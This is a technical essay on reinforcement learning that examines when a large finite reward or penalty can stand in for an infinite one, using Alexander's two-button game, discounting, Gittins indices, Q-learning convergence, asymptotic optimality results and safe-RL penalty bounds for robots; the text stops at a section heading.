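The decision was close without discounting, but it is not close at γ = 0.99. After press 512, the next million is worth about 5,883 at the moment of choice, nearly sixty times as much as the red presses it would displace, which are worth about 99. After press 1,024, when the wait has doubled, the next million is worth about 34, roughly a third as much as the red presses, which are worth about 100.

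The planner will wait much longer than its effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 presses, but this planner will wait more than 900. Hutter measures the horizon by the time it takes for the remaining weight to fall by half, about 69 presses here. He remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, but he scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A planner with γ = 0.95 will wait up to 211 presses for a million, because a reward that size can be halved many times and still be worth more than pressing red.

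Changing γ alone can reverse a choice in other settings too, and not always in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in which the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². The agent goes right only for middling values of γ, because when γ is very low it barely counts the 50, and when γ is very high it counts the loss almost in full. With the two buttons, however, raising γ lowers the interest on the red rewards, so it can keep the planner on blue for longer but can never make it leave sooner.

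### Looking past the next reward

The condition on M compares red with only the next blue reward. A planner that looks only that far ahead can choose the wrong button. Suppose a different blue button gave nothing for 999 presses and then a million on every press. At γ = 0.99, the first million is worth only about 44 at the start, less than the 100 from red, so the planner would reject blue. This would be a mistake, because the whole stream of millions is worth about 4,361.

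Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give a case where the error is subtler. The agent holds a reward of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes, losing 1 for each box it opens, but it can keep only one reward. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. Opening the first box gives the larger expected immediate improvement, but the agent's expected net reward is 11.3 if it starts with the first box and 11.4 if it starts with the second. They add that in other cases of this kind the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

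Their remedy is an index named after the mathematician John Gittins, which rates an uncertain option by the sure option that would be equally good. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) gives the classical version for repeated choices with discounting. It divides the discounted total of a button's rewards up to some stopping point by the discounted number of presses. The index is the highest average that any stopping point gives. Gittins proved that always pressing the button with the highest index is the best policy over an endless run, if each button's condition changes only when the agent presses it and its next step depends only on that condition. The blue button meets these requirements for a planner that keeps count, because the button's next step depends only on the count.

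Red's index is 1. Just after a blue reward, stopping at the next one gives an average of

γⁿ⁻¹M(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ).

Stopping at the second reward instead of the next one would mix the average up to the next reward with the average for the following wait, which is lower because that wait is twice as long for the same M. The waits in Alexander's game never get shorter, so the best stopping point is always the next reward and the one-reward test is safe. Setting blue's index equal to red's index of 1 gives back the condition on M. At γ = 0.99, blue's index is about 59 after press 512 and about 0.34 after press 1,024.

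The same calculation shows that the planner never gives up partway through a wait, because blue's index rises as the next reward gets closer. If someone else pressed blue 107 times after the planner had left it at press 1,024, the next reward would be 917 presses away, and the planner would return to collect it. The planner stays away only because it would have to make those 107 presses itself.

### Why a larger M only postpones the switch

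The obvious fix is to raise M. Without discounting, this works fairly well, since each doubling of M adds about one more reward. With M = 1,000,000,000,000, the planner stays on blue until press 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. At one press per second, that takes roughly 35,000 years, which is longer than any designer needs to worry about.

With discounting, the same million-fold increase has very little effect. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold increase in M adds about 229 presses to the longest acceptable wait, so increasing M to a trillion raises the limit from 917 to 2,292 presses. The planner collects two more rewards and leaves after press 4,096.

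The following table gives the value that M must exceed for a wait to be worth it.

| Wait n | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1,784 | about 2.9 million |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | about 3.6 million | about 6 × 10³⁷ |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | about 3 × 10³¹ | about 10²⁸⁸ |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 4 × 10⁴⁵⁸ | roughly 10⁴⁵⁷⁹ |

The last entry is far beyond what an ordinary program can hold. Double precision, the usual computer format for numbers with decimals, goes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. At γ = 0.99, a reward of that size justifies a wait of only about 70,000 presses, so the planner would leave blue after press 131,072. (In practice M would have to be a few times smaller, because the planner must be able to add several such rewards together, but this costs it fewer than 200 presses of patience.)

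For any finite M and any fixed γ, then, there is a last blue press, but the reason depends on whether rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the red rewards add up until they exceed M, as the Archimedean property guarantees. With discounting, the total red reward is bounded, since at γ = 0.99 even an endless run of red is worth only 100. But each press of delay also multiplies the value of M by γ, so after enough presses M is worth less than a single red reward.

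Hutter makes a related general point about discounting: "For every (effective) horizon, there is a task that needs a larger horizon". He has in mind a succession of tasks, with chess needing more foresight than noughts and crosses. In Alexander's game, a single task eventually needs a larger horizon than any fixed one, if the agent plays for long enough.

Now suppose the planner keeps the infinite reward and discounts it. Alexander takes ω to be the smallest infinite ordinal, a number for the first position after all the whole numbers, and multiplying an ordinal by 0.99 is not defined. The two-entry lists used for single choices can be discounted, with (1, 0) for ω and (0, 1) for a red reward. A blue reward n presses away is then worth (γⁿ⁻¹, 0), and red forever is worth (0, 1/(1 − γ)). The planner compares the first entries and chooses blue, because γⁿ⁻¹ is above 0 however long the wait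 is.

A discounting planner with a true ω presses blue every time, provided it calculates exactly. Even one press of red would delay every later blue reward by one press, which multiplies the first entry by γ, and no gain in the second entry can make up for that.

### Discounting that grows more patient

So far, each press of delay has reduced a reward's value to the planner by the same fraction. The waits in Alexander's game grow in proportion to the time already spent on blue, which suggests that a planner whose patience also grew might do better.

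Hutter recommends weights with this property. If the reward on the k-th press of the run is weighted by 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's effective horizon after k presses is about k more presses. Because each press has a fixed weight, the agent doesn't change its plans merely because time passes.

With M = 1,000,000, such a planner presses blue without a break until press 524,288. It then switches to red, because the first red reward it would have to forgo now counts for about four times as much as the reward at the end of the wait. As the run goes on, the planner gives neighbouring presses more nearly equal weight. After roughly 490,000 presses of red, it goes back to blue, waits out the 524,288 presses, collects another million and then leaves blue for good. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, a 2017 paper that tested a simulated planner on a choice between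 an instant reward and a delayed one, found the same pattern with weights of this family. The agent was at first too short-sighted to go for the delayed reward, but after some time it began to collect it.

This patient planner gets 21 blue rewards, the same number as the planner without discounting. No scheme can yield more if it never counts a later reward for more than an earlier one. The next wait is 1,048,576 presses long, so the planner would give up more than a million red rewards, each counting for at least as much as one unit of the blue reward at the end.

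Another alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then slowly as the delay grows. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) says humans and animals often discount this way. A simple version gives the next press a weight of 1, the one after it 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, and restarts the sequence at every press.

After blue press 2,048, an agent with these weights must wait another 2,048 presses for the next blue reward. Pressing red now is worth 1, while delaying all the later blue rewards by one press loses only about 0.27, because the weights hardly change at that distance. The second and third red presses, worth 1/2 and 1/3, also outweigh the loss from delay, but the fourth, worth 1/4, does not. The agent's best plan is therefore to press red three times and then return to blue. But after each red press it recalculates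 from the new starting point and makes the same plan again, so it never returns to blue.

The planner in the 2017 experiments also did this, and the paper describes the agent as "eternally procrastinating". With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, it planned at every step to take the instant reward for one more step and then go for the larger one, so it stayed where it was.

### A changed choice and a mistaken one

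Alexander concludes that the finite rewards will mislead the agent into finding the sure reward from red more worthwhile. This conclusion makes two separate claims, that an agent with M in place of ω will at some point behave differently and that it will then be making a mistake.

The first claim holds for every planner with a fixed M considered here, if it plays for long enough and scores its rewards by a total or a discounted sum. It doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance, since these planners know the schedule and remember every press. Nor does it depend on the particular figure of a million. (A designer could let the blue reward grow with the wait, a fix that Alexander himself raises, but then M is no longer one number.)

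Whether the second claim is true depends on how we judge the planner's choice. The planner makes no mistake if we judge it by the rewards it receives. If a blue reward really is worth 1,000,000 and a red one 1, then red is the better choice after press 1,048,576, and staying on blue would be a mistake. The planner is "misled" only if the rewards don't match what the designer wanted.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) words the reward hypothesis so that the designer's goal is distinct from the reward the agent maximises, which is supposed to express that goal. In Alexander's example, the designer values the blue reward at ω by stipulation, so no number of red rewards is worth giving up one blue reward. The planner's switch is then a mistake by the designer's standard, and it happens because the designer supplied a finite number. But a designer who would be relieved to see the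 agent stop after 12 days of pressing, and collect something in the next 12, doesn't value the blue reward at ω. For this designer a finite M is right, and the switch may be what they want.

The discount factor makes another kind of mistake possible, unrelated to ω. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares how several fields treat decisions about waiting, observes that reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience. It is convenient because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, standard planning methods have strong convergence guarantees when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Even the theoretical ideal agent of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* depends on such a choice, and that work calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary element in its model.

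A designer might value a blue reward at exactly 1,000,000, no matter when it arrives, and correctly set M to that number. If the designer then sets γ = 0.99 because the software works well with it, the planner leaves blue after 1,024 presses, or 17 minutes at one press per second, when by the designer's own values it should stay for 12 days.

The conclusion changes if the discount factor represents a known, constant risk of not surviving to collect the rewards, a reading that *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* develops. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently after each press, the chance that it lasts from press 1,024 to the next blue reward is about 1 in 29,000. A designer who values that reward at a million should want the planner to switch to red, which is worth about 100, because a 1-in-29,000 chance of a million is worth only about 34. But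 if the designer values the reward at ω, they should want the planner to stay with blue, even after press 2,048, when the chance of reaching the next reward is about 1 in 860 million.

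## The same buttons with a counter, a fixed cycle or a known end

Alexander offers the two-button game to show that the critic's logic "breaks down in non-Markov environments". The game is non-Markov because the blank panel doesn't show how often the agent has pressed blue. But its waits also grow without limit, and it never ends. Changing one of these features at a time shows which of them prevents a large finite reward from standing in for an infinite one. Alexander's paper doesn't contain these variations, but the figures for them follow from the rules of each game.

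### A screen that shows the count

Suppose we add a screen that shows the number of blue presses so far and change nothing else about the game. The next blue press gives a reward if the screen shows 1,023 and gives 0 if it shows 1,024. The number on the screen and the agent's choice of button now determine the reward and the next number, so the game is Markov. It has infinitely many states, one for each number the screen can show.

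Showing the count on the screen doesn't help a planner that already keeps count in its memory. With any finite M, the planner switches away from blue after the same press as before, and a larger M only delays the switch. The finite reward therefore fails in a Markov environment too, so hidden history can't be the cause.

### A cycle of 100 presses

If the screen is removed and the blue button gives a reward on every 100th press, the game is non-Markov again, but a planner that knows the cycle and remembers its presses never has to wait more than 100 presses for a reward.

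Without discounting, 100 presses of blue bring in M and 100 presses of red bring in 100, so any M above 100 keeps the planner on blue, where ω would also keep it. At γ = 0.99, the condition for a wait of 100 presses to be worth it is

M > 99 × (0.99⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 171.5.

An M of 1,000,000 is far more than enough. It is still enough at γ = 0.9, where the threshold is about 339,000, but not at γ = 0.8, where it is about 20 billion. Every discount factor between 0 and 1 has some M that works, because the wait never gets longer.

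### A known end

The final case returns to Alexander's schedule, with rewards on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but now the agent knows that it has T presses in all. An agent that values the blue reward at ω collects as many blue rewards as it can and spends its remaining presses on red. If T is 1,000,000, the last blue reward it can reach is the twentieth, on press 524,288, which leaves 475,712 presses for red.

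A planner that adds up its rewards with a finite M does the same if that last blue reward is worth the wait. The wait starts after press 262,144 and lasts another 262,144 presses, so any M above 262,144 is enough. For other values of T, the last wait takes up half of the blue presses and so at most half of T. Any M above T/2 therefore works, as long as T is at least 2. (With a single press, M must be above 1.)

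Discounting makes this much harder. At γ = 0.99, a run of a million presses would need an M of roughly 10¹¹⁴⁶, which is finite but too large for any ordinary program to store as a reward.

| Game | Markov? | Longest wait | M that works without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's game | no | no limit | none |
| With a screen showing the count | yes | no limit | none |
| Blue pays on every 100th press | no | 100 | any above 100 |
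| Alexander's schedule, T presses in all | no | at most T/2 | any above T/2 |

The finite reward fails in the two games whose waits have no limit, and works in the other two. Alexander is right that the critic's logic fails in some non-Markov environments, including his game. But it holds in others, and it fails in his game because the wait has no limit.

### Why some M works in every finite Markov environment

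Alexander's statement has a more charitable reading. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov environment with finitely many states, and his game can't occur in one. With discounting, the critic is right about such environments in the sense that each has a large enough M.

To prove this, write each reward as a pair, with the number of ωs first and the ordinary reward second. A fixed deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. For such a policy π and a starting state s, let A(π, s) be the expected discounted sum of the first entries and B(π, s) the expected discounted sum of the second. A planner with ω compares policies by A and uses B only to break ties, while a planner with M compares them by M × A + B.

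1. With k actions and m states, there are kᵐ fixed deterministic policies, which is a finite number.
2. Neither planner needs any other kind of policy. Shakerinava and colleagues recall that in an ordinary finite Markov decision process with discounting, some fixed deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. They prove that this remains true when rewards are lists and the agent compares them lexicographically.
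3. Suppose A(π, s) is greater than A(ρ, s) for two policies π and ρ. The planner with ω prefers π. The planner with M agrees if M × (A(π, s) − A(ρ, s)) is greater than B(ρ, s) − B(π, s).
4. Let D be the largest difference in B between any two policies with the same starting state, and let d be the smallest non-zero difference in A. Both exist because there are finitely many policies and states. If M is above D/d, the left side in step 3 is at least M × d, which is more than D, and the right side is at most D. So the planners agree.
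5. If A(π, s) and A(ρ, s) are equal, both planners go by B and agree again.

An M above D/d therefore ranks all the fixed deterministic policies as ω does, and the best one under M is also best under ω. (If no two policies differ in A, there is no d, and any M works.)

The 100-press cycle is an example, if the state includes the hidden count from 0 to 99. Red doesn't change the count, so a policy that starts at 0 either presses blue at every count or reaches a count where it presses red forever. At γ = 0.99, always pressing blue gives A ≈ 0.583 and B = 0, while always pressing red gives A = 0 and B = 100. Dividing 100 by 0.583 gives 171.5, the same threshold as before. If the proof has to cover every starting count, d falls to about 0.216 and D/d rises to about 464, but an M of 172 is still enough, so the formula gives a safe M but not always the smallest one.

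The proof fails for the game with the screen because that game has infinitely many policies. Some of them press blue up to a given reward and red from then on. At γ = 0.99, switching to red after press 2,048 instead of press 1,024 adds about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to A, and switching after press 4,096 instead of 2,048 adds about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. These differences shrink towards 0, so there is no smallest one and the proof has no d to divide by.

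### One M for each environment, but none for all

Both D and d depend on the environment, so the designer has to know something about it before choosing M. For example, if blue gives the reward M on every n-th press, the game has finitely many states once the planner keeps count, so for each n there is an M that works. But with M = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.99, the planner gives up on blue if n is 918 or more, and for any other M, a long enough cycle has the same effect. A designer with a finite list of such environments can use the largest M that any of them needs, but if the list is infinite, there may be no largest M.

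M may also need to be large when there is no waiting. The two gambles that give the large reward with probabilities 0.5000001 and 0.5 needed an M above 5,000,000, because d was only a ten-millionth.

The critic's claim therefore holds if the designer chooses M after seeing the finite environment, but it can fail if the designer has to choose M first. Alexander's game is worse for the critic than either case because it puts longer and longer waits one after another in a single environment, so even a designer who knows all its rules can't find an M that stays large enough.

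### Learners that keep no count

The planners above know the schedule and remember every press. An agent that must learn from the blank panel has a harder task, and hidden history matters more.

Two hypothetical learners treat Alexander's game as a single situation that neither button changes, so they only need to compare the immediate rewards of the two buttons. Each keeps one estimate of the reward for a blue press and correctly values a red press at 1. With M = 1,000,000, both start by pressing blue and switch to red when their estimate for blue falls below 1.

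One learner uses the average of all its past blue rewards. By press 16,777,216 it has collected 25 rewards, and the next is due on press 33,554,432. Its average falls to 1 on press 25,000,000, and it switches to red one press later. At one press per second, the switch comes after about 289 days, compared with 12 days for the planner without discounting.

This learner stays on blue far longer than the planner because it looks back at its past rewards, while the planner looks ahead to the next wait. It collects 25 blue rewards to the planner's 21, which is better by the standard of ω. But it actually receives less reward in total, with 25 million units after 25 million presses, while the planner, which left for red much earlier, has about 45 million.

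The other learner uses a fixed step size of 0.1, a common choice when a learner should give recent rewards more weight. After each blue press, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. A reward of a million raises the estimate by about 100,000, and each zero then lowers it by 10%. After the reward on press 128, the estimate is about 100,124. It falls below 1 after another 110 presses without a reward, so the learner leaves blue after press 238.

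By then the agent has collected eight million units in 238 presses, and another million is only 18 presses away. It leaves because the learner uses the same estimate for a press just before a reward as for a press long before one. Replacing ω with a finite reward doesn't cause this mistake, since even a designer who valued the blue reward at a million wouldn't want the agent to leave at this point.

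Occasional exploration helps for a while. If the learner keeps trying blue once in every 100 rounds, it will reach press 256 after about 1,800 rounds, receive a million and return to blue. It then stops pressing it regularly after 110 zeros, at press 366, which is 146 presses before the next reward. At one try in 100 rounds, those presses take about 14,600 rounds, and the gaps keep growing.

In the 100-press cycle, both learners can succeed if they keep pressing blue until the first reward. The averaging learner needs an M above 199, because its average is lowest just before the second reward, when it has received one reward of M in 199 presses. The learner with a step size of 0.1 needs an M of about 339,000. A planner with γ = 0.9 needs the same M, because the learner discounts past rewards by 10% per press, just as the planner discounts future ones. Hidden history can raise the M that an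 agent needs from about 100 to hundreds of thousands, even though the longest wait is the same.

### When Q-learning finds the right values

Q-learning normally relies on the Markov property, but it can sometimes converge without it. In *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter (2018) consider an agent that sorts its histories into a finite number of states. They prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values if any two histories in the same state have the same optimal value for each action, even if what happens next differs between them. The condition is necessary because otherwise one number per state and action couldn't represent the optimal values.

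Each Q-learning update moves an estimate towards a target. In a non-Markov environment, the rule for computing the target depends on the history. But if the condition holds, all these rules have the same fixed point, the optimal values, and on average each moves the estimates towards it by at least the same factor. The order in which the agent encounters the histories then doesn't matter.

The blank panel in Alexander's game doesn't meet the condition. With M = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.99, pressing blue after press 1,023 is worth 1,000,099, which is a million now plus 99 for pressing red from the next press onwards. Pressing blue after press 1,024 is worth 99. Both situations look the same to the agent, and no single estimate can equal both values.

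The theorem also requires bounded rewards, which rules out ω, and requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The step sizes must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. Averaging meets this condition with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A constant step size of 0.1 doesn't, because its squares also add up to infinity. The averaging learner fails in Alexander's game as well, so better step sizes alone can't make up for a missing count.

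The screen would restore the Markov property but leave Q-learning with a different problem. Pressing blue permanently advances the count, so the agent can press it only once at each count. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every count, it can't meet the requirement in the usual proof of convergence that it try each action infinitely many times in each state.

Majeed and Hutter tested their result on two small examples. In the first, two hidden situations shared a state, although the chance of staying in that state was 1/2 in one situation and 0 in the other. Q-learning still converged to the correct values, about 4.74 and 5.26 for the two states. In the second, the agent had to enter the right keys, and the chance that the environment accepted a key depended on the share of keys it had accepted before. Q-learning succeeded there too, but Majeed and Hutter had chosen the rewards to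 cancel the effect of history on the values. The examples show that Q-learning can work in some non-Markov environments, but they don't show that such environments are common.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes these environments as the largest class in which Q-learning can converge. This is best read as convergence to the optimal values, because other researchers have proved that the estimates can converge to other values. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, Kara (2026) studies learning when long-run averages settle down and the influence of the past fades fast enough. Under conditions of this kind, Q-learning's estimates converge when it divides its observations into a finite number of cells. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* gives an earlier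 theorem for Q-learning with a table of estimates. Kara explains that the estimates converge to the values of an auxiliary Markov environment that matches the long-run averages of the real one.

In the 100-press cycle, a learner that keeps pressing both buttons at random gets M on 1 in 100 of its blue presses. In the matching Markov environment, every blue press gives M with probability 1/100, so blue is better whenever M is above 100, whatever the discount factor. With M = 150 and γ = 0.99, the learner therefore settles on blue, while a planner that counts presses chooses red at the start of a cycle.

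In Alexander's game, the share of blue presses that give a reward falls towards 0. A Markov environment that matches this average has a blue button that never gives one, so red is better there for every finite M.

*Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning, converges even if the agent's internal state isn't Markov. But the result can still fall short of the best possible one, and the paper notes that limiting this gap takes structure that non-Markov environments in general don't have.

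In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) instead compare the agent with policies whose performance it can judge in a reasonable time. They measure this time by a policy's reward averaging time, the smallest τ such that, from any history and for any number of steps T, the expected average reward over T steps is within τ/T of the policy's long-run average. Their agent uses an optimistic form of Q-learning, and its guarantee holds in any environment, Markov or not, but weakens as τ grows.

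Always pressing blue in the 100-press cycle gives a τ of 0.99 × M, because the number of rewards is never more than 0.99 away from T/100. In Alexander's game, always pressing blue has a long-run average reward of 0, but the total reward grows without limit, so no finite τ is large enough.

The paper's own example is closer to the 100-press cycle. The agent runs a service station and observes only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays $1, and fast service costs $0.50 per step. Slow service is free, but it damages the station's reputation. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. In 200 simulations, the optimistic learner did better than a policy of always using slow service, although it never observed the reputation directly. Two simpler agents stuck with slow service, although one of them occasionally tried fast service for a while.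 The hidden history goes back only twelve customers, so the benefit of regular fast service arrives soon enough for the optimistic learner to detect it.

### Agents that remember everything

Even an agent that remembers its whole history has to decide how long to keep trying a button that gives no reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could eventually act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer program can simulate. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best possible value in each such environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds only on average over time.

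They proved that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal under any discounting that a program can compute. Their proof also uses two buttons, called up and down.

1. In one environment, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. An agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop pressing down for long stretches.
2. A second environment is the same until the agent has reached that point. From then on, a long enough unbroken run of down makes down pay 1 on every press.
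3. The agent never completes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. Its rewards in the second environment never exceed 1/2.

At γ = 0.99, a run of 29 presses is enough for the proof. With values scaled so that a reward of 1 on every press is worth 1, starting such a run is worth about 0.75, while the agent gets at most 0.5. This failure comes from a delayed reward that the agent has no reason to expect. It involves neither ω nor a large M, since the only rewards are 0, 1/2 and 1.

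Whether an agent can achieve weak optimality depends on the discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that achieves it for a fixed discount factor by exploring at random in bursts. At step t, it begins a burst of about log t steps with probability 1/t, so the bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. Between bursts, it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. No computer could run this agent exactly.

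With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), which make an agent more patient over time, no deterministic agent can be even weakly optimal. The proof uses a button that starts to give a high reward only after an unbroken run from press t to press 2t. Like Alexander's waits, these runs grow with the time already spent. An agent that keeps trying them loses too much reward on average, and one that stops may miss the better reward.

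Part of the limit disappears if the agent can act randomly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that the 2011 result on strong optimality covers only deterministic agents. A randomized agent can explore ever more rarely without ever stopping, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Their agent makes exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to begin one when it expects to learn more. They prove that it is strongly optimal, with probability 1, in every computable environment, including those with chance, if its horizon stays bounded, as it does with a fixed discount factor.

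Their result covers Alexander's game if the designer replaces ω with M and scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. But the agent then learns to act well by those rewards, and the best policy for them gives up on blue when the waits become too long. Better learning prevents mistakes like the one at press 238, 18 presses before a reward of a million, but not the switch that even a planner with full knowledge of the schedule makes.

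Agents can also do well if they know more at the start. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally at every step if it knows that its environment is one of a finite list. For example, it might know that the blue button gives a reward on every n-th press, for some n up to 1,000.

These definitions of optimality ignore what an agent permanently loses. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally, since no policy could do better from there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two environments. In the first, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't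 be sure of avoiding the action that leads to 0.

The two-button games have no such trap, because the agent can always return to either button. But an infinitely bad outcome, such as a patient's death, is usually permanent. An agent that has to cause a death to learn how bad it is may still satisfy all of these definitions afterwards. A designer who wants to prevent the death therefore has to give the agent a penalty, or some other warning, before it acts.

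## Penalties for unsafe states: how large is large enough

Engineers who train controllers for robots and vehicles often penalise failure, and many choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Some safety researchers have instead calculated how large it has to be. Their results are the strongest practical argument for using a finite penalty, because under certain conditions it makes an agent avoid failure whenever it can, as an infinite one would. Let P be the size of the penalty, so that a failure brings a reward of −P.

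In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general result for deterministic systems. A system can reach a state where failure is unavoidable before it actually fails, as when a speeding car is too close to a wall to stop. The viability kernel is the set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. Under mild assumptions about the system, some finite penalty P makes every optimal policy stay inside the kernel and collect as much reward as any safe policy can. Any larger P also works. They add that the smallest sufficient P is often impossible to compute.

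A designer doesn't need to know the smallest safe P if a formula gives a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives such a formula for disasters that come soon after the action that causes them.

### When disaster follows within a known time

Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, it will hit the pedestrian however hard it brakes, so its state is irrecoverable. The engineer has to list the violations, such as a collision, but doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable. The formula requires only a number H such that failure always comes within H steps of the action that made it unavoidable. For the car, H is at most the time it takes to brake to a stop.

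After a failure, the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives −P on every step. Before that, its rewards lie between r_min and r_max. In a deterministic environment, a fatal action and a safe one compare as follows.

1. The fatal action brings at most r_max on each of the first H steps and −P on every step after that. It is worth at most (r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Pγᴴ)/(1 − γ).
2. After the safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it receives r_min on every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).
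3. The safe action is better if r_min is greater than r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Pγᴴ. Solving for P gives

P > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With any such P, a fatal action is never optimal when a safe one is available. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the condition is P > γ⁻ᴴ − 1. The table gives the thresholds for γ = 0.99. Its last column shows P/(1 − γ), the single penalty at the moment of failure that is equal in value to the endless series of penalties.

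| Steps until disaster (H) | P per step must exceed | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.11 | about 11 |
| 100 | about 1.7 | about 173 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | about 4.4 × 10⁴³ | about 4.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

(Thomas and colleagues count H from the state after the fatal action. Strictly, this adds one to the exponent, which raises the first threshold from 0.106 to 0.117.)

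The numbers in the first two rows are surprisingly small. A designer who fears a crash within ten steps needs a penalty of less than a hundred. The required penalty depends on the position of the rewards as well as their range. If they lie between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the formula gives −0.89 for H = 10, so no penalty is necessary, because the agent already loses enough by giving up its future rewards.

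The last two rows show how much depends on H. A single penalty of 1,000,000 is large enough for disasters up to 916 steps away. A planner with γ = 0.99 would wait almost the same number of presses, 917, for a blue reward of 1,000,000. The two calculations are nearly identical because in both the agent weighs a run of ordinary rewards against one large amount at the end.

Thomas and colleagues' bound on H therefore limits the wait before failure. They acknowledge that it excludes states from which failure is inevitable but can take arbitrarily long. If such states exist, no single P is guaranteed to be large enough.

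Even a known H can be too long in practice. Suppose a treatment has a side effect that kills the patient after 20 years. If the agent acts once a month with γ = 0.99, H is 240 and the formula gives a P of about 10. If it acts once a day with the same γ, H is about 7,300 and P has to exceed 10³¹.

### When the safer action also carries a risk

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to environments with chance. Suppose that after a safer action the agent can keep its risk of ever failing below u, while after a dangerous one it fails within H steps with probability at least v, whatever it does next. For rewards between 0 and 1, P has to exceed

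(1 − vγᴴ)/(vγᴴ − u).

Take γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a dangerous action that leads to failure at least half the time. If the safer action's risk is below 1%, any P above 1.24 is enough. If its risk can be as high as 40%, P has to be above 10.5, and at 45% it has to be above 250. (The appendix remarks that v can never exceed u. If that were so, the denominator would be negative and no positive P would qualify, so the formula needs a gap between the two kinds of action, as in this example.)

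At 46%, no penalty is guaranteed to be enough. In the worst case, the safer action's failures come at once and the dangerous action's failures come ten steps later, when discounting has reduced their weight by about 10%. The agent then prefers the dangerous action, although that action is more likely to end in disaster. An infinite penalty wouldn't change this, because an agent that discounts would shrink it by the same factor, so the designer would have to change the discounting.

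Small disturbances can also push an agent into failure when it plans to pass close to danger. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) connects robustness against such disturbances to entropy regularisation, a common bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. It reports that this approach, which also works by changing the reward, made controllers more resistant to disturbances in tests.

### Tests on simulated robots

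Thomas and colleagues added their penalty to a learning program and tested it on four simulated robots: the hopper, cheetah, ant and humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give the robot a constant bonus for staying upright. The researchers removed this bonus because it would have rewarded safety on its own, as rewards between 1 and 2 do in the formula.

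The program learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate ten-step runs from states the robot has already been in. After every episode, it recalculates the penalty P from the smallest and largest rewards so far. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, P is about 1.106 × (r_max − r_min) − r_max. The true H for these robots was unknown, so Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten, and chose ten because it worked slightly better.

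Over five runs per method, the program earned rewards similar to or better than those of several safe-learning methods that don't learn a model, and it committed a fraction of the violations. With P set to 0, the same program learned about as quickly but committed more violations, so a penalty roughly the size of the ordinary rewards was enough to reduce them.

The robots still fell during training, because the guarantee applies to an agent that has already found the optimal policy. Thomas and colleagues also prove a version for an agent with an imperfect model. This agent considers a set of possible next states, which must include the true one, and assumes the worst one will occur. In the tests, however, they averaged over several models, because assuming the worst seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. The results support using the penalty in practice, but they don't test the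 guarantee.

### A penalty for agents that can't avoid all risk

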